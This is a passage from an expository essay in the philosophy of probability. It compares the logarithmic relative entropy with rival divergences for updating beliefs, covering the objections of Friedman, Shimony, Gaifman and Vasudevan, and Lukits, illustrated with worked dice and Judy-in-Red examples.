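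Friedman and Shimony's proof needed an outcome whose value equals the prior mean, as the two does here. Shimony removed that condition in 1973, showing that for any quantity with at least three distinct values, higher-order probabilities can support the logarithmic update from a uniform prior only if they rule out a change of mind in advance. In 1987 Teddy Seidenfeld extended the objection to conditional probabilities by proving that messages like the officer's always lower the probability of the condition, which here is that Judy is in Red.

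Gaifman and Vasudevan wanted an argument that also applies to people without higher-order probabilities. They call an updating rule deceptive if it lowers the probability of some particular event whenever it changes anything. Judy's rule is deceptive because it lowers the probability of Red whenever the odds are not even. Before the message arrives, she will pay 50p for a ticket worth £1 if she is in Red. After hearing odds of 3 to 1, she will sell it for 47p. Anyone who knows that the officer is about to give odds other than evens can make a certain profit from her, without knowing what the odds will be. Judy also knows that such odds are coming, so it is hard to believe that 1/2 was her real opinion about Red.

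Some philosophers reject arguments that combine bets made at different times, because a person may have had a good reason to change their mind in between. Gaifman and Vasudevan answer that the update is a default, which Judy must follow unless she can give such a reason. They also construct a version in which she accepts all the bets at once, some conditional on which message she receives.

Their proof for conditional probabilities shows why Red falls. The logarithmic relative entropy is the sum of two terms, one for changing Red's total probability and one for changing the odds inside Red. In Judy's case the second term is r × 0.131, where r is Red's new probability. Reducing r slightly from 1/2 adds almost nothing to the first term and lowers the second by more, so some reduction always lowers the total. They extend the result to chi-square.

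For expected values, they prove that the logarithmic update from a uniform prior is deceptive whenever a shorter run of neighbouring values has the same average as the full set. On an ordinary die, the faces two to five average 3.5, so their combined probability drops below 2/3 whatever new mean we learn. If no smaller group of values has the same average as the full set, the update isn't deceptive. They mistakenly give a die with the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 as an example of this. All six values average 11/3, but so do 2, 4 and 5, whose combined probability falls below 1/2 for every other mean. With the values 1, 2 and 4, updating on the mean is not deceptive, though by Shimony's theorem it still lacks higher-order support.

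How do the rivals do on the same tests?

| Measure | Red after odds of 3 to 1 (was 0.500) | Two to five after a mean of 4.5 (was 0.667) |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.444 | 0.667 |
| Logarithmic relative entropy | 0.467 | 0.598 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.483 | 0.567 |
| Reversed relative entropy | 0.500 | 0.537 |

The reversed measure avoids the problem for Judy but does worst on the die. Gaifman and Vasudevan's proof for the die uses only the fact that the updated probabilities form a convex curve when plotted against the score. The curve is convex for every member of the power family with η below 1. At η = 1, which is chi-square, the curve is a straight line and the total probability of faces two to five stays the same. Above 1, that total rises, at least for small changes in the mean. Chi-square passes only if the person is sure that the mean lies between about 2.33 and 4.67, because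 outside that range some face drops to zero and the curve is no longer straight.

So only η = −1 passes the test for conditional probabilities, and only η = 1 passes the test for means. None of these rules passes both, which is a serious objection to treating any of them as a complete account of learning, but it doesn't favour a rival over the logarithmic measure. Conditioning on the message passes both tests because its possible posteriors always average to the prior, but it requires Judy to have an opinion about which messages the officer might send.

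### Replies from Jaynes's side

Jaynes answered Friedman and Shimony by denying that the higher-order probabilities make sense. He argued that a statement such as "the expected score is 2.5" describes a probability distribution, not an event we can assign a probability to. Friedman and Shimony had suggested this reply themselves. It doesn't help with the bets, since Judy only needs to admit that the officer might give uneven odds.

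A better reply is that Jaynes used the method to choose a prior, not to revise one. The uniform distribution is then only a step in a calculation, and nobody loses money by betting on it. Gaifman and Vasudevan agree that this removes the conflict between old and new beliefs, but they still find the result strange. Suppose a bag contains apples and pears, some of each are expensive, and someone with no prior is about to learn what share of the apples are expensive. Whatever the share turns out to be, the method will assign a probability of at most 1/2 to drawing an apple. If the person learns about the pears instead, that probability will be at least 1/2, so they can choose which fruit to bet on by choosing which share to learn.

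Gaifman and Vasudevan offer a defence of Jaynes. He thought the method applied only when the constraints include every physical influence on the experiment, which requires a good deal of knowledge. His example was a die with hollowed-out spots. The six has five more spots than the face opposite it, the five has three more, and the four has one more, so the die is slightly lighter on its high faces. The differences in probability between opposite faces should then be in the ratio 5 to 3 to 1. This makes the average score the relevant quantity, and someone who knows all this isn't choosing arbitrarily between questions.

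The defence is sound, but it gives limited support to the logarithm. Probabilities with those differences lie on a straight line, as chi-square gives from a uniform prior. The logarithmic measure gives an exponential curve that is nearly straight when the bias is small, so the two are hard to tell apart. Jaynes needed a further assumption about how people make dice to argue for a convex curve. Without it, there is no reason for faces two to five to lose probability.

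*Putting in the Numbers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the abstract of another defence of the method, which attributes such paradoxes to a failure to distinguish four kinds of constraint. It treats Friedman and Shimony's objection as a misunderstanding of ignorance. We can apply this idea to the three-sided die. Someone who knows that the expected score is the relevant quantity, but not its value, knows more than someone who knows nothing relevant. If they think every value from 1 to 3 is equally likely, they should average the logarithmic answers over those values. The probability of a two is then 0.236 rather than 1/3, and learning the expected score can raise or lower it.

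This restores coherence but limits the logarithmic measure to supplying the distribution for each possible expected score. The person must then update by Bayes's theorem, conditioning on the expected score within their wider opinion. If they instead take (0.382, 0.236, 0.382) as a new prior, learn that the expected score is 2.5 and minimise the logarithmic relative entropy again, the probability of a two becomes 0.195 rather than the intended 0.268.

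### Does updating need a proper distance?

Lukits, who criticises squared distance, also finds that the logarithmic measure behaves badly as a measure of how far apart beliefs are. He objects, among other things, that it breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. He shows this with Holmes's suspects. The logarithmic relative entropy from the squared-distance posterior, (1/2, 5/12, 1/12), to the prior, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), is 0.0715. Going through the Jeffrey posterior, (1/2, 3/8, 1/8), takes two steps of 0.0112 and 0.0566, which total only 0.0678.

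In the other direction, from the prior to the squared-distance posterior, the detour and the direct route are equal, since 0.0589 + 0.0101 = 0.0690. This is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. If the constraint is linear, the divergence from the prior to any permitted distribution equals the divergence from the prior to the nearest permitted distribution plus the divergence from that one to the distribution in question. The logarithmic measure therefore behaves more like a squared distance than a distance, and squared distances also violate the triangle inequality. A straight walk of two miles has a squared length of 4, while the squared lengths of its two one-mile halves add up to 2. Lukits himself cautions against holding divergences to standards meant for distances.

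The triangle inequality can't rule out an updating rule, because any divergence can be rescaled to satisfy it without changing how it ranks candidates. For example, let D be the logarithmic relative entropy. We can replace D with a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 + D/(1 + D) for different ones. The new measure ranks candidates in the same order as D, so it gives the same updates under every constraint. Its nonzero values all lie between 1 and 2, so the sum of any two is at least as large as any third. The numerical scale does matter, however, when we weigh a divergence against a loss.

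Lukits's other complaint concerns asymmetry. A cyclist expects that if B is uphill from A and C is uphill from B, then C is uphill from A. The logarithmic measure breaks this pattern:

| From | To | Divergence | Divergence back |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.0487 | 0.0437 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.0589 | 0.0566 |
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.0499 | 0.0541 |

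The relative entropy of each of the two stages is larger going out than coming back, but for the whole move it is smaller going out. Lukits says that no epistemic intuition tells us which direction will have the larger relative entropy for a given pair of distributions. With two outcomes, moving from an uncertain distribution to a more certain one always has a smaller relative entropy than returning. The middle row shows that this pattern fails with three outcomes.

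The figures are correct, but updating never requires comparing the divergence from one distribution to another with the divergence in the opposite direction. The person updating has one prior and compares the divergences from it to different candidate posteriors. If we multiply every divergence from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) by 1.1, the divergence to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) becomes 0.0549, which restores the pattern in the table without changing any update. The complaint matters to someone who, like Lukits, wants a map of all possible beliefs, but not to someone who only wants to know what to believe after learning a constraint.

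### Outcomes with a prior of zero

The logarithmic measure has another asymmetry that does affect updates, since updating with it can't raise a probability from zero. Moving from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to (0, 0.5, 0.5) is ordinary conditioning and has a divergence of 0.511, but the reverse move has an infinite divergence.

Every member of the power family with η of 0 or more keeps zero probabilities at zero, including chi-square and the Tsallis and Rényi measures with α of at least 1. Members with negative η, such as the Hellinger measure and the reversed relative entropy, can raise a probability from zero, as can squared Euclidean distance. Suppose a quantity has the values 1, 2 and 3 with prior probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and we learn that its mean is 2.2. Because the mean is above 2, the value 3 must have some probability. The logarithmic measure and chi-square therefore give no answer, while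 Hellinger gives (0.133, 0.533, 0.333) and the reversed measure gives (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

This looks like an advantage for the rivals until we change the mean to 1.9, which doesn't require the value 3 at all:

| Measure | Posterior for 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic relative entropy | 0.100, 0.900, 0 |
| Chi-square | 0.100, 0.900, 0 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.183, 0.733, 0.083 |
| Reversed relative entropy | 0.275, 0.550, 0.175 |
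| Squared Euclidean | 0.300, 0.500, 0.200 |

If the prior was zero because the quantity can't equal 3, the last three answers are absurd, and anyone using those measures must add the impossibility as a constraint every time. If the prior was zero because nobody had thought of the value 3, it may deserve some probability, but a constraint on the mean is a poor basis for deciding how much.

Caticha advised keeping zero for what we are certain is false. Gaifman and Vasudevan explain why nobody can follow this advice completely. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that we can use a prior of a standard kind to construct a hypothesis that the prior handles badly, however much evidence supports it. Later work extended the result, and Gaifman and Vasudevan conclude that no one can build a prior that treats every hypothesis they might encounter appropriately. A scientist who notices an unexpected pattern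 in some data may want to give a new law a probability of 0.8 when it previously had none. The logarithmic measure can't make this change, but neither can ordinary conditioning by Bayes's theorem. The Hellinger measure would let the scientist reach 0.8, but only by stating 0.8 as the constraint, so the judgement about the new law would still have to come from elsewhere.
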